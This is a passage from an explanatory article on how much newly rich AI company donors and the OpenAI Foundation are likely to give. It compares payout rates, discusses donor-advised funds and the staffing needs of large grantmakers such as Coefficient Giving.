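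These percentages are shares of different amounts, though. Reich's 1–1.5% is how much the wealthy give, presumably as a share of everything they own. The 10%, from a widely shared essay by Nan Ransohoff, is a share of only the money its owners have already set aside for charity. Someone who pledges a fifth of their fortune and gives away a tenth of the pledge each year is giving 2% of their wealth annually, not much above Reich's figure. An Anthropic founder who has promised 80% would give 8% at the same rate.

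Berger accepts 10% as a rough assumption, and Forbes reports a similar ratio from Jamie Hackleman, who heads the philanthropy centre at JPMorgan's private bank. Hackleman thinks up to $300 billion could go into philanthropy over the next few years, with about $30 billion of it given each year. Both forecasts concern people who mostly cannot sell their shares yet. Reich's rate describes what happened in two earlier waves of new wealth, despite public campaigns to get the rich to give. Short timelines may lead AI donors to give at a higher rate, though many also have Forethought's reasons to wait.

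Reich calls donor-advised funds a scandal, although they appear to pay out quickly in the table. A donor puts money into an account at a charity, gets the whole tax benefit at once, and recommends grants from the account later. The law sets no minimum payout, and the firm that manages the account earns fees for as long as the money stays there. Reich says such firms are already courting Anthropic employees. Berger is less worried. The funds hold about $300 billion, equal to half a year of American charitable giving, and he understands that they pay out around 20% a year.

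Reich accepts the reported average payout of 15–20% a year, but points out that nobody publishes figures for each fund. The average would be 20% if half the money sat in accounts that paid out 40% a year and the other half in accounts that paid nothing. He advises people who need a donor-advised fund for tax reasons to commit to giving away 10 or 20% of it every year. A donor-advised fund is also poor protection against value drift. The donor cannot take the money back but still advises on where it goes, so a donor whose values change will recommend different grants.

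### What the largest funders plan

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a view closer to Manifund's than to MacAskill's. Berger said in July 2026 that donors who have cash today should probably try to spend it faster, and that his organisation was trying to do so. He reasoned that if much more money is coming, the most cost-effective funding gaps may soon disappear, so it makes sense to fill them now. His other reason was that Coefficient Giving wants to build organisations that can absorb the money when it comes.

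He gave no percentage, so it is unclear whether or where the plan would fall within Manifund's range. By Berger's comparison, Coefficient Giving was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025, which suggests roughly $800 million a year across all its causes. In its early years it mainly directed the money of one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. An adviser of this kind can recommend faster spending, but its donors decide how much to release.

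The OpenAI Foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. Berger roughly estimated that it has $200 billion, so the promise is about 0.5% of its assets, less than Reich's rate for the wealthy. The foundation's first year is a poor guide to later ones because it has to hire staff and find projects, and because most of its wealth is a stake in one company. Reich noted that the foundation could legally keep its promise by moving the money into a donor-advised fund, where the money might sit for years. Berger doubted that the foundation would do this or think it was allowed to.

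The OpenAI Foundation's legal status may affect its spending more than its promises do. It is technically a public charity, which doesn't have to meet the 5% rule, but Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation. Based on its current value, it would then have to pay out around $10 billion a year, ten times what it promised for 2026 and more than the Gates Foundation spends.

Giving at that speed requires a large staff. Reich finds that rich donors in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to spend everything in their lifetimes and to avoid employing many people, and that they can usually manage only two of these. The Gates Foundation also meant to stay small and now employs between one and two thousand people. Coefficient Giving has 180. Reich recommends that individual donors avoid building a large staff by giving large sums to existing grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving.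 He has a connection to Coefficient Giving, having sat on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow his organisation's advice, partly because about half of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which will make its own decisions. Reich advises that foundation to hire more people if it wants to give away $100 billion quickly.
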